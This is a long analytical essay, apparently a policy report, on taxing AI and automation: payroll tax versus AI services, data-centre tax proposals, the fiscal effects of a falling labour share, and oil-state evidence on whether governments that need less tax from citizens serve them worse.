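Michel also argues that the 5% comes largely from ignoring tax that firms will pay later, but Acemoglu and colleagues do value deductions according to when firms take them. Zwick's narrower criticism is that they estimate the profit tax rate from yearly receipts, which dip whenever firms bring deductions forward. Correcting for this would raise the estimated profit tax rate but lower the 5% only slightly. With full expensing, the profit tax rate doesn't change the effective tax on a machine that a corporation buys with shareholders' money. If the corporation borrows to buy the machine,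 a higher rate lowers the effective tax because it makes the interest deduction worth more.

That leaves the employer's payroll tax, which Michel accepts as the only significant difference between hiring a person and buying a machine. Michel argues that the tax doesn't penalise hiring, because workers pay for it through lower wages. But Michel also says the tax changes workers' behaviour, and that weakens the argument. If lower wages lead some clerks to quit, the firm has to either pay more to replace them or give their work to a machine. So the payroll tax can lead to automation even if employers bear none of it.

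### A clerk or an AI service

Suppose a firm can either pay an employee to do a job or spend the same amount on an AI service that does it equally well. The table uses UK rules for 2026–27 and US rules for 2026. It leaves out US state taxes and unemployment insurance, and assumes the American employee is single and has no other income.

| | UK employee | UK AI service | US employee | US AI service |
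|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary, or price before VAT | £40,000 | £40,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax | £5,250 | £0 | $3,825 | $0 |
| VAT that the firm pays | £0 | £8,000 | $0 | $0 |
| VAT that it reclaims | £0 | −£8,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Cost to the firm | £45,250 | £40,000 | $53,825 | $50,000 |
| Cost after the saving in profit tax | £33,938 | £30,000 | $42,522 | $39,500 |
| Income and payroll tax that the employee pays | £7,680 | – | $7,645 | – |

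The employee costs 13% more than the AI service in the UK and about 8% more in the US. Profit tax doesn't affect those percentages.

For most firms, the 20% VAT on the AI service doesn't offset the payroll tax on the employee, because they reclaim the VAT. A bank that can't reclaim any of it pays £48,000 for the AI service, 6% more than the employee costs. In the US, some states charge sales tax on online software, and firms generally can't reclaim it. At a rate of 6%, the service would cost $53,000 and the gap would shrink to less than 2%. The gap disappears for very small British employers, who don't have to pay the first £10,500 of employer's payroll tax, exactly the amount due on two of these employees.

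All of this assumes that taxes don't change the salary. If employees bear the whole payroll tax through lower pay, the tax gives the firm no reason to prefer AI. At the other extreme, the British employee might refuse to take home less than the current £32,320. Without any tax on labour, the firm could then hire them for £32,320, so taxes raise the cost by 40%. The US figure is 27%. Acemoglu and colleagues include this whole gap between the firm's cost and take-home pay in their labour tax rate, but how much of it the firm bears depends on how wages respond.

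### Cheaper machines and jobs

Most studies of tax and automation examine what happens when a government makes machines cheaper. Bonus depreciation is useful for studying this because some industries gain much more from it than others. Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato (2020) compared American counties that gained a lot from it with counties that gained little. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, the comparison showed 3.3% more investment and 2% more employment in the counties that gained more, and no change in wages.

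Zwick and James Mahon found that firms that bought more equipment because of the tax break also spent more on wages. But Selale Tuzel and Miao Ben Zhang found that such firms employed more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. Cheaper equipment can let a business grow while it replaces some of its staff. In France, Philippe Aghion and colleagues found that automation raised employment in industries that face foreign competition but not in others.

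These results are evidence against the idea that every tax break for machines reduces employment. They are weaker evidence about automation, because bonus depreciation covers lorries as well as robots. A county's new jobs may also have moved from neighbouring counties.

*Robots on Sale* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) followed Japanese firms before and after the government introduced a tax credit for productive equipment, and found that eligible firms adopted more robots. So firms respond to the price of robots. The effect of payroll tax on robot adoption would be a more direct test of the argument about equal treatment, but there is hardly any research on it.

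### South Korea's smaller tax credit

South Korea made automation more expensive. In 2017, it decided to cut a tax credit for equipment that raises productivity, starting in 2018. The credit fell from 3% to 1% of the price for large companies and from 5% to 3% for medium-sized ones, while small firms kept 7%, according to The Korea Times' *Don’t tax the robot* (2025). (ITIF (2026) gives the cut for large companies as 7% to 3%, which appears to be an error.)

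Holtmann, Braun and colleagues compared firms and industries affected by the change with unaffected ones, before and after 2018. Investment in automation fell sharply in industries where many firms lost part of the credit, and the affected firms hired more people. Firms that were short of cash cut their investment overall, while the rest moved money from robots to other uses. Braun (2026), in *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation*, adds that those uses were more productive and concludes that the old credit led companies to buy too many robots.

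This is the best evidence that taxing machines more heavily can protect jobs, but the fall was surprisingly sharp for such a small change. For a large company, the price of a £100 robot after the credit rose only 2%, from £97 to £99. Some firms may have brought purchases forward to beat the deadline.

Two other policies make the result harder to interpret. South Korea raised its minimum wage by 16.4% in 2018, which probably affected small firms most. If small firms responded by hiring fewer people and buying more machines, large firms would seem to have done the opposite by comparison. The government also raised the top profit tax rate that year, which gave the largest companies another reason to invest less.

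Even if the tax credit caused the whole change, the extra jobs at large firms may not have increased national employment. Some of the new employees could have come from small firms, which could still claim the full credit for replacing them.

### Tax breaks for data centres

In the US, the debate about equal treatment has moved to data centres. Ron Wyden published a plan in August 2026 and draft legislation on 23 October. The draft would stop data centres from using bonus depreciation, research credits and the tax breaks for investing in poor areas known as opportunity zones, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). It would also impose a new tax on data centre operators to fund help for workers. Wyden released the draft alongside a bill to strengthen unemployment insurance and support people who retrain after losing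 their jobs to AI.

The August plan, the Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* (2026), would make operators pay a new tax of a "low single-digit" percentage of their receipts. It would exempt small local operators and ordinary company IT departments, and most operators would pay less if some of their equipment dated from before 2024.

A company that runs its own AI models in its own data centre might have no receipts from them, so for the largest operators and customers, the government would estimate minimum receipts from the data centre's costs plus a profit margin. Suppose a data centre costs $3 billion a year, including a share of the price of its chips and buildings. With a 20% margin, its receipts would count as at least $3.6 billion, and a 3% tax on that minimum would be $108 million.

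The *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill from the Virginia Democrat Mark Warner, would deny bonus depreciation to AI data centres without adding a new tax. *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* (Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson, Tax Foundation) estimates that the bill would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. But the yearly amount would fall from $6.9 billion in 2027 to below zero by 2034, because companies would still take the same deductions, only later.

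Ending bonus depreciation would barely raise the price of AI. Under the ordinary schedule, a company would deduct the cost of its chips over six tax years. At a 21% tax rate and 5% interest, the delay would make chips about 2% more expensive to use. If chips account for 40% of the price of an AI service, that price would rise by less than 1%, which is small compared with the 8% gap between the American employee and the AI service. A 3% tax on receipts would raise the price more if operators passed it on.

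Roundtable Weekly's *Senate Proposal Would Impose Tax Penalties on Data Centers* (2026), from a property industry group, objects that data centres would have to deduct their equipment more slowly than other businesses do. This is accurate, since bonus depreciation is open to every industry. Wyden replies that data centres don't need the help because the largest companies are already spending about $700 billion on them this year. That is a reasonable argument for saving public money, though not for equal tax treatment.

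Some states do give data centres special treatment. Virginia exempts their equipment from sales tax, a break worth nearly $2 billion in fiscal 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse* (2026). The sales tax in northern Virginia is 6%, so the exemption reduces the cost of chips by about three times as much as bonus depreciation does. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wants a federal tax equal to any state or local tax incentive for a data centre (Bramwell, *Ohio Senator Wants to Wipe Out Data Center Tax Breaks Nationwide*, 2026). If the goal is equal treatment, these incentives are a better target than bonus depreciation.

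### What would settle it for AI services

Evidence about robots may not apply to AI services. A factory owner can buy a robot a few months early to claim a tax credit, but then has to keep it for years. A firm that rents an AI service can start or stop within a month, so it may respond to tax much faster.

Tax could also matter less than it does for robots, because the price of AI changes so quickly. If token costs keep halving every year, as Bain found, AI becomes cheaper by the whole 13% British gap in about two months. Unless AI's price stops falling, the payroll tax may only lead firms to automate a job slightly sooner than they otherwise would. (AI agents use more tokens for each job, so the cost of a finished job may fall more slowly.)

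A UK tax change offers a good test of whether taxing workers causes automation. In April 2025, the UK raised the employer's payroll tax from 13.8% to 15% and lowered the salary at which it starts from £9,100 to £5,000. It also gave small employers a larger allowance. The yearly bill for a firm with two employees on £40,000 fell from about £3,500 to nothing, while a firm with 100 employees on that salary now pays about £88,000 more a year. Researchers could compare how much firms of different sizes spent on AI services before and after the change, though they would need to account for the minimum wage rise that month.

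Researchers could also use VAT and sales tax to test whether taxing software slows automation. They could compare the call centres of banks and insurers, which generally cannot reclaim VAT, with those of retailers, which can. They could also compare Maryland, which began charging a 3% sales tax on many software and data services in July 2025, with most of its neighbours, which did not.

Data on AI spending wouldn't be enough by itself, because a firm may buy AI to help its staff rather than replace them. Researchers would also need data on wages and the hours people spent on tasks AI can do. If British wages grew more slowly after April 2025 and spending on AI didn't change, payroll tax is probably not a cause of automation. If wage growth didn't slow, and the firms with the largest tax increases bought more AI and cut hours on those tasks, the case for equal tax treatment would be much stronger.

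## How much revenue is lost when income moves from wages to capital?

When automation moves income from wages to capital, governments collect less tax on each pound that moves. But AI should also make the economy larger, and at European tax rates, fairly modest growth would make up for quite a large fall in labour's share of income. Public finances are at greater risk if public spending has to grow with the economy, or if AI profits are taxed much less than other income from capital.

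### The arithmetic

Revenue depends on output Y, labour's share of it s, and the tax rates on labour and capital, τL and τK:

revenue = Y × [τL × s + τK × (1 − s)]

According to *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, average tax rates in the EU are 37.0% on labour and 19.6% on capital. At those rates, each percentage point of output that moves from wages to capital lowers tax revenue as a share of output by 0.174 percentage points.

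Revenue falls in absolute terms only if the shift from wages to capital is much larger. In the table, AI raises output from £100 to £120, and labour's share falls from 60% to either 50% or 20%.

| | Before AI | Labour share falls to 50% | Labour share falls to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | £100 | £120 | £120 |
| Wages | £60 | £60 | £24 |
| Income from capital | £40 | £60 | £96 |
| Revenue if all capital income pays 19.6% | £30.04 | £33.96 | £27.70 |
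| The same, as a share of output | 30.0% | 28.3% | 23.1% |
| Revenue if the extra capital income pays nothing | £30.04 | £30.04 | £16.72 |

When labour's share falls to 50%, workers still earn £60, the whole gain goes to capital, and revenue rises by 13%. When labour's share falls to 20%, revenue drops by 8% despite the larger economy. Revenue is lower than before once labour's share falls below 31%. Faster growth lowers that threshold, and if output grows by more than 53%, the government collects more than before even if nobody earns a wage.

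This assumes that AI owners pay the average rate on capital. If their extra income pays nothing, perhaps because companies keep reinvesting it, revenue starts to fall as soon as total wages do, which happens at a labour share of 50%. (The example leaves out VAT, which would bring in more if people spent the extra income.)

Higher revenue may not cover higher spending, though. If the government spends £30.04 at the start and its spending grows in line with output, it will need £36.05. With labour's share at 50%, it collects £33.96 and has to borrow about £2.

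### What AI could do to American debt

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) adds AI to the Congressional Budget Office's long-term projections. Without extra growth from AI, federal debt reaches 175% of GDP in 2056. The paper presents four scenarios as illustrations, without assigning probabilities.

In the mildest scenario, AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth in most of the private sector, and everyone's income rises in proportion. GDP ends up 16% higher, and debt ends up lower by 39 percentage points of GDP. Higher revenue as a share of GDP accounts for only 2 of those points. About 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. For example, Social Security payments to people who have already retired rise with prices, not wages.

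Debt falls further, by 49 points, if all the extra income goes to the richest fifth of households. They pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9%, compared with 20.6% for all households, so greater inequality improves the budget. Debt is roughly the same in a version where 2% of workers also lose their jobs, because that version assumes other people's work makes up for theirs.

The government loses much more revenue when income shifts from labour to capital. In the most disruptive scenario, AI adds a percentage point a year to productivity growth, the number of workers falls by 6%, and all the extra income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth. GDP is 35% higher after 30 years. If the government could tax the gains at 25.9%, debt would be 94 points lower than projected. But Dynan and colleagues estimate that it would collect only 15% of them, so debt would be only 49 points lower.

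Their 15% tax rate depends heavily on what kind of income AI generates. They assume that half will be the normal return on new investment, taxed at about 10%, and that half will come from existing assets and economic rent, taxed at 28%. The average is 19%, which they lower to 15% to allow for evasion. With the same allowance, the rate would be about 8% if all the income were normal return and 22% if it were all rent. The Treasury would therefore collect a larger share of AI income if more of it were monopoly profit, which is a form of rent, although that would be bad for customers.

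They leave out the wages that displaced workers lose to capital, which probably matters little in their scenario. If workers get 60% of income and the 6% who lose their jobs earn average pay, 3.6% of GDP moves to capital. Taxing it at 15% instead of 20.6% reduces revenue by about 0.2% of GDP a year. The omission would matter far more if AI replaced most workers, but none of the four scenarios covers that.

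The larger doubt is about spending. Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be partly illusory, because Congress has usually kept spending outside the largest benefit programmes roughly stable relative to GDP. A Brookings paper, *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, finds that a very large productivity gain could cut annual deficits from about 6% of GDP to 2%, but that more than half of the benefit could disappear if the gain came from AI. The reasons are the shift towards capital income, longer lives, more people on income support, higher interest rates and an AI arms race.

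### Why European deficits could grow with the economy

European governments pay for most schools and hospitals out of taxes, so *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* models the cost of public services as well as revenue. In its main scenario, the share of tasks done by machines rises by 5 percentage points in private industry and by 2.5 points in public services. Each of these tasks initially costs 20% less when a machine does it than when a worker does.

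Output grows by 12%, total wages by 2.8% and income from capital by 23%. Revenue from taxes on wages and capital therefore grows by between 9% and 10%, more slowly than output. Labour's share of income falls by about 4.5 points. Multiplying this fall by the 17.4-point gap between the tax rates on wages and capital gives a revenue loss of 0.79% of output. Higher costs for public services bring the increase in the deficit to 0.87% of output.

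This result assumes that public services grow by 11.3%, in line with what people want as they get richer. If governments kept services at today's level, the deficit would shrink by 1.54% of output instead. They could expand services by 7.3% without changing the deficit. With AI, governments could therefore afford better services at existing tax rates, but not all the improvement people would want.

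The deficit grows slightly more if public services automate as fast as private industry (0.92% of output) than if they don't automate at all (0.83%). Automation makes each service cheaper, but it also makes the economy grow, and people then want more services. The additional income all goes to capital, and the government collects a smaller share of capital income than of wages.

How much a country's deficit grows depends mostly on the gap between its labour and capital taxes. The gap is about 7 percentage points in Luxembourg, where the deficit grows by 0.41% of output, and 29 points in Slovakia, where it grows by 1.43%. Foreign ownership of the new capital could matter even more, raising the EU's deficit by 2.9% of output if the owners pay tax on it only in their home countries.

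In the model, pensions and other cash benefits grow as fast as output. If they grew only as fast as wages, spending on them would be lower by about 1.5% of output, which would more than cover the larger deficit. Governments would then be balancing their budgets by letting pensioners' incomes fall behind those of capital owners.

### When competition removes the profits

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* looks much further ahead, to a country where machines do nearly all the work and foreigners own the AI models. Companies keep adding robots and data centres until the equipment earns only enough to replace what wears out. A company whose robots earn £100 a year and need £100 of replacements has no profit, so a 25% profit tax would collect nothing. A 15% tax on everything the robots earn would collect £15.

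This is why corporate tax raises almost nothing in the simulation, while the 15% robot tax still raises 1.5% of output. AI developers still earn large profits because competitors can't reproduce their models, but the local firms that use the models deduct the fees from their taxable profits. A 10% levy on AI revenue raises 3.7% of output because it reaches the developers' profits. But if developers respond by supplying less AI, output eventually falls by about a fifth.

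Real investors would stop adding equipment once it earned only the normal return, but expensing already exempts that return from profit tax. The more important assumption is that AI developers keep a quarter of the value added in office and other cognitive work as rent. This figure is illustrative. If competitors could copy the models, customers would get much of the rent through lower prices, and the levy would raise less.

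### Why the results differ

*When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*, by Ieong, Saputra and colleagues, is more pessimistic than the American and European studies. It models an average OECD country in six scenarios. Total tax revenue over ten years is roughly flat in the most favourable scenario and 15% lower in the least favourable. Subtracting support for displaced workers increases the loss to 28%.

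| Study | Country | Tax on the extra capital income | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynan and colleagues | US, federal government | 15% | Debt is 49 points of GDP lower than projected in the most disruptive scenario |
| *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* | EU | 19.6% | The deficit grows by 0.87% of output if services meet demand, and shrinks by 1.54% if they stay fixed |
| *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* | A country that imports AI | Almost none from corporate tax | A robot tax raises 1.5% of output and a levy on AI revenue 3.7% |
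| Ieong and colleagues | Average OECD country | Varies, with some gains untaxed | Revenue over ten years is between flat and 15% lower |

Most of the apparent contradiction between the American and European results comes from government spending. In the American projections, much of it grows more slowly than the economy, as it does in the European model when services are held fixed. Both then show an improvement. In both, the government also collects less of the gains because they go to capital.

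Total revenue falls only if wages fall a long way or much of the new income escapes tax. Ieong and colleagues allow for both. They note that profits may go to companies abroad, and that people may receive some of AI's benefits as cheaper or free services, which add nothing to taxable income. Still, 15% is a large loss, because at the European tax rates in the earlier example, total wages would have to fall by about a fifth to produce it, even if none of the extra capital income were taxed.

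### American wages and tax receipts in 2026

Labour's share of income is already at a record low in the US. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 52.7% of output for businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. It was 63.9% at the start of 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). On a broader measure covering the whole economy, employees' pay and benefits are 49.6% of national income. 2026 could be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

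Most of the decline in workers' share of national income came before AI could have caused it. The share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010 (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). The economist Gregory Daco also thinks the recent productivity gains predate AI (Roytburg 2026, *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*). But the share fell by one percentage point between the first and third quarters of 2026, much faster than the average of 0.1 to 0.2 points a year in the long declines that *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* reviews. Two quarters are too few to establish a new trend.

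Wages have not fallen. Over the year to the third quarter, hours worked rose by 0.2% and hourly pay by 4.2%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Total pay therefore grew by about 4.4% before inflation, so the payroll tax base is still growing. After inflation, total pay rose by about 0.9% while output rose by 2.6%, and profits per unit of output at non-financial corporations rose by 18.7%. The US therefore resembles the milder case in the first table, where the economy grows and most of the gain goes to capital.

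Total hours worked are a crude measure of AI's effect on jobs. They could stay flat while law firms and banks stopped hiring graduates and hospitals hired more nurses. Payroll tax revenue would hold up at first, but income tax revenue would fall if the new jobs paid less.

The fall in labour's share since 2000 has probably reduced government revenue. Businesses outside farming make up about 75% of the economy, so an 11-point fall in their labour share moves about 8% of GDP from labour to capital. If the government collects 25.9% of wages and 15% of capital income, the rates that Dynan and colleagues compare, it loses about 0.9% of GDP a year. Yet they find no trend in federal revenue relative to GDP over the past six decades. Changes in tax law and faster growth in high incomes, which are taxed at higher rates, have probably offset the loss.

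Corporate tax receipts fell sharply during fiscal 2026, probably because of the 2025 tax law, even though profits were growing. Total federal revenue still grew by about 3%. Crosby reports that corporate profits grew by 9% in the second quarter of 2026, and they later reached a record share of national income, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Revell (2026) reports in *Federal budget deficit hits $2T in first 11 months* that the federal deficit had reached $2 trillion after eleven months, but a deficit also depends on spending and interest, so it is a poor measure of the tax base.

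### Do AI companies pay profit tax yet?

The leading AI developers still have little or no profit to tax. In June 2026, according to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, they did not expect to be consistently profitable until about 2029 or 2030, though Anthropic was aiming to get there slightly earlier. OpenAI was reportedly spending well over a dollar for every dollar of revenue.

Their past losses will also reduce their tax bills once they become profitable. American companies can use past losses to offset up to 80% of a later year's taxable profit. A developer with $10 billion of accumulated losses that then earned $4 billion a year would owe $168 million in each of the first three years, instead of $840 million. The government could therefore collect much of the tax on an AI boom years after the boom.

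The developers' engineers and suppliers still owe tax on what they earn during this delay, so the money doesn't necessarily go untaxed. Chip-makers and cloud companies already make large profits, though the biggest technology companies' low tax bills for 2025 show how much deductions can save them.

### How to tell whether AI is responsible

Labour's share can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Economists disagree about how much of its long decline comes from automation, from workers' weaker bargaining power or from changes in how businesses record income, according to International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026). If a consultant becomes a partner and takes a share of the profits instead of a salary, the statistics may count less of the same income as pay. Profit shifting can also distort the figures. Ireland's labour share looks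 low partly because multinationals book profits there that they earned elsewhere.

AI also makes labour's share of income harder to measure, because chips wear out or become obsolete quickly. Suppose an economy produces £100, pays £53 in wages and spends £15 replacing old equipment. Workers get 53% of output, or 62% of what is left after replacements. If replacements rise to £18 and wages fall to £51, labour's share of output drops by two points, but workers still get 62% of what is left. Labour's share after depreciation, which Michel's measure uses, is therefore the better figure to track.

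| What to watch | What AI would do | What else could explain a change |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's share by industry, after depreciation | It falls fastest where firms use the most AI | Weaker bargaining power or new accounting habits, if it falls at similar rates everywhere |
| Hiring and total pay in office jobs that AI can do | They fall while the same firms' output grows | A recession, if output falls too |
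| Payroll tax as a share of GDP | It keeps falling while tax rates stay the same | A tax cut, or faster growth in pay above the limit for Social Security tax |
| Profit tax as a share of profits, adjusted for new laws | It falls as AI companies earn more of all profits | Deductions that are open to every industry |

None of these signs is convincing alone. A bank that uses AI heavily might also have moved its call centre abroad, which would lower its American wage bill too. Researchers could check by comparing it with banks that moved similar jobs abroad but used little AI. They could also compare countries, since a fall caused by the 2025 US tax law shouldn't appear in Germany or Japan.

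The American figures don't yet pass these tests. Labour's share of income has fallen, but the decline began decades before AI. Total pay is still growing, and the drop in profit tax revenue followed a change in the law. The evidence that AI was eroding the tax base would be much stronger if payroll tax revenue showed a sustained fall relative to GDP while rates stayed the same, with the losses concentrated in industries that use AI heavily.

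## Do states that can do without their citizens' taxes serve them worse?

A government that lost revenue from wages could replace it by taxing AI companies or owning their shares. According to the political half of the disempowerment argument, it would then have less reason to care what its citizens want. No government depends on revenue from AI yet, but many have depended on oil, and researchers have run experiments on what people do when a government starts to tax them. Since about 1980, oil money seems to have helped authoritarian rulers stay in power. There is far less evidence that it harms established democracies.

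### Why rulers bargained with taxpayers

The theory starts from early modern Europe, where wars became too expensive for rulers to fund with income from their own lands, so they had to tax their subjects. The sociologist Charles Tilly and others argue that the subjects resisted until they got something in return, including a say in government. The political scientist Margaret Levi describes a similar bargain, in which rulers make concessions because taxes are cheaper to collect from people who have agreed to pay.

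Suppose a king can take £100 a year from his landowners by force, but soldiers and informers cost him £40, so he keeps £60. If he lets the landowners meet in a parliament that approves his taxes, they pay £90 and collecting it costs him £10. He now keeps £80, so he will accept the parliament as long as the power he gives up is worth less than £20 a year to him. If someone then finds oil worth £1,000 a year on his land, the parliament still brings in an extra £20, but he can easily do without that money.

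Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2014), in *Taxation, Non-Tax Revenue and Democracy*, explain that governments in Levi's theory have to bargain with mobile taxpayers, who can take their wealth elsewhere. AI companies can move their profits and build their next data centres abroad, whereas an oil field can't leave the country, and a state that owns one has nobody to bargain with. So the theory predicts that a government living on taxes from a few AI companies would answer to those companies, because they would be its taxpayers.

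The theory may not hold everywhere. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, quotes the Middle East specialist John Waterbury, who found that heavy taxes in the region had caused revolts but little pressure for democracy.

### What oil did to 113 countries

Ross tested the link between oil and democracy with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He used each country's oil exports as a share of GDP to predict its democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 10, five years later. He also accounted for income, the country's earlier democracy score, the Muslim share of its population and whether it was a long-standing OECD member.

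Oil exports at Kuwait's or Nigeria's level, about 45% of GDP, lowered the score by about 1.5 points. Metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but food exports did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and its income mostly goes to them rather than to the state.

The effect was larger in poor countries. In the model, a country of 20 million people that starts exporting $10 billion of oil a year loses 0.93 points if its income was $800 per person, but only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. Ross adds that large oil discoveries had no discernible effect of this kind in Norway, Britain or the US.

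Low taxes explain only a small part of the result. When Ross added the share of government revenue that came from personal and corporate taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. Adding government spending instead reduced it by 7%, and adding military spending by 6%. The tax effect also faded within two or three years, so people seem to respond to a tax rise quickly or not at all. These are crude tests, but they suggest that making citizens pay more tax would undo only some of the damage. A ruler with a large independent income can still use it to reward supporters and pay for security forces.

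The democracy score measures political rights, and a government can deny those while paying for good hospitals. According to research that Ross cites, Saudi Arabia spent oil money on programmes that reduced the pressure for democracy, and Mexico's oil boom in the 1970s helped to keep one party in power. These governments spent heavily to keep people quiet, whereas Drago and Laine expect governments to neglect people they don't need. So a state that doesn't need its citizens' taxes may still look after them if it has some reason to fear them.

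### Which came first, the oil or the autocrats?

Comparing countries with each other can make oil look harmful when something else explains the difference between them. For example, an oil state might score 2 for democracy and its neighbour without oil 8, even though the oil state had already scored 2 before it found oil. Researchers address this with country fixed effects, which in practice compare each country with its own past. In a footnote, Ross reports that oil was no longer statistically significant under this method.

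Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared countries with their own past, using data going back to 1800, and found no sign that oil or minerals held democracy back. They judged that 45 of 53 countries that relied on natural resources had benefited or been unaffected. They argued that earlier studies had confused cause and effect. For example, a government too weak to collect income tax may depend on oil because it has no other source of money.

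Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied using the same data. They pointed out that no country produced $100 of oil per person, in 2007 dollars, before 1918. Only four did in 1949, and 49 did in 2006. Foreign companies also kept most of the profit until the 1970s, when governments took a larger share by nationalising the industry or renegotiating its contracts. Most of the two centuries of data are therefore weak evidence about what happens when a government depends on oil revenue.

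When Andersen and Ross allowed oil's effect on democracy to change around 1980, they found that oil strongly inhibited democracy afterwards, even when they compared countries with their own past. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 of oil per person, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500.

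They also criticised the count of 45 unharmed countries. Haber and Menaldo had looked at whether each country became more democratic after it gained resource wealth, but democracy was spreading in most of the world. If an oil state's democracy score rises from 2 to 4 while the scores of similar countries without oil rise from 2 to 7, its score might have been three points higher without oil.

The reply is convincing about recent decades, because there is a good historical reason for the effect to appear when it did. It is less convincing about the size of the effect, because democracy spread through Latin America and eastern Europe in the 1980s and 1990s, often in countries with little oil, and those countries' histories could explain some of the difference.

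If the nationalisation explanation is right, oil did most of its political damage after governments took the profits from companies. Heavy taxes on AI or a public fund would also move profits from companies to governments, so they could do similar damage.

Prichard and colleagues tested the theory more directly, using data on what governments collected rather than what countries produced. More non-tax revenue was consistently associated with less democracy, but the link between higher taxes and more democracy was mixed. This suggests that a ruler's other income does more harm than a lack of taxpayers. The published version, *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (2018), also attributes the effect to government revenue rather than to a country's resource income as such.

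How researchers classified an AI tax would matter a lot in such data. Ross puts taxes on company profits in the same category as taxes on wages and sales. Prichard and colleagues separate taxes on natural resources from other taxes, because a levy on a few oil companies doesn't connect the state to its people. By the same logic, a tax that five AI companies pay should count as close to oil revenue, although it is legally a tax.

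### When the oil runs down

If oil money keeps rulers in power, losing it should weaken them. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) examined 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Fifteen years after the peak, their democracy scores were about 9 points higher on a 100-point scale than expected from the general trend among these countries. The difference was about 13 points in countries whose production peaked after 1980 and about 20 points in the larger producers among them, though there were only six of those.

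Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak and was down by about 10 percentage points of GDP after ten years. Protests for democracy increased and elections became more competitive. The timing is persuasive because democracy scores showed no unusual trend before the peak. But the improvement was more modest when Andersen and colleagues compared these countries with countries that had no oil. The oil countries that peaked after 1980 had been falling behind and then mostly stopped.

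A country's oil fields eventually run down whatever its ruler wants, but income from AI might not run out in the same way, because data centres can be replaced for as long as someone pays for them.

### Taxpayers in Kananga and Blora

Studies of whole countries can't show how individual taxpayers behave. Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* examines their behaviour in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 the provincial government tried for the first time to collect property tax from ordinary residents there. It chose at random which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods its collectors would visit. The collectors went door to door, registered the owners, wrote a tax number on each house and asked for payment on the spot.

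The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. The government also held town hall meetings and set up a drop box for anonymous evaluations of its work. About 16% of people in the neighbourhoods without collectors attended a meeting or submitted an evaluation, and the share was about 5 percentage points (31%) higher in the taxed neighbourhoods. Weigel measured participation an average of eight months after the collectors' visits, and estimates that a typical participant gave up about a day's household income to take part.

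People on the tax register were more likely to take part, but those who had paid were no more likely to do so than those who had not. In most comments at the meetings, people asked for better services or more inclusive politics in exchange for paying in future, and one resident who complained about erosion asked, "so why should we pay?" Weigel concludes that bargaining explains the evidence best, though the campaign also convinced people that the government had become more capable and was worth talking to.

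The tax brought in just under 5% of the provincial government's revenue, so a tax doesn't have to be large to get people involved. But the government wanted the money, and residents could refuse to pay it.

Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, compared taxes with windfalls, meaning government revenue that citizens don't pay. The experiment took place in the months before a 2010 local election and involved 1,863 people in Blora, an Indonesian district that depends heavily on central government transfers. One group paid a simulated tax and learned how much of the district's budget came from taxes. Another group paid nothing and learned how much came from windfalls.

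The tax group was more willing to monitor the government and more likely to withdraw support from the incumbent, but there was little evidence that it was more willing to take part in politics. Paler traced the difference to a feeling of ownership, which grew when people thought that taxes paid for more of the budget. The windfall group was less interested in finding out what the government did, but no more tolerant of waste. Other researchers reran the analysis and reproduced seven of the eight results they checked, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*, an entry in a database of replications.

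Both experiments support the claim that taxing people makes them more attentive to government. But the experiments measured what citizens did and thought, not whether the government then treated them any better.

### Where AI differs from oil

Established democracies seem to cope with resource wealth much better than other countries do. Prichard and colleagues cite two studies which found that it prolongs authoritarian rule but has little effect on democracies. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that the US and Canada stayed democratic through the resource booms of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, and that oil arguably paid for decades of democracy in Venezuela. (Venezuela has since lost its democracy.)

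These examples are reassuring about a democracy that gets some of its revenue from AI, but less so about one that gets nearly all of it from AI. In Ross's ranking of countries by oil exports as a share of GDP, mostly for 1995, the highest-ranked rich democracy was Norway, at 13%. Neither the US nor Britain was in the top 25. No rich democracy on the list depended on oil nearly as much as Kuwait did, so there is no good precedent for one that gets most of its revenue from AI.

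Norwegians also kept working after they found oil. Their government still collected income tax and needed nurses and engineers. Ross describes a theory that democracy grows partly because educated workers with specialised skills can bargain with those in power. Oil wealth may fail to create such a workforce, but AI could take bargaining power away from one that already exists.

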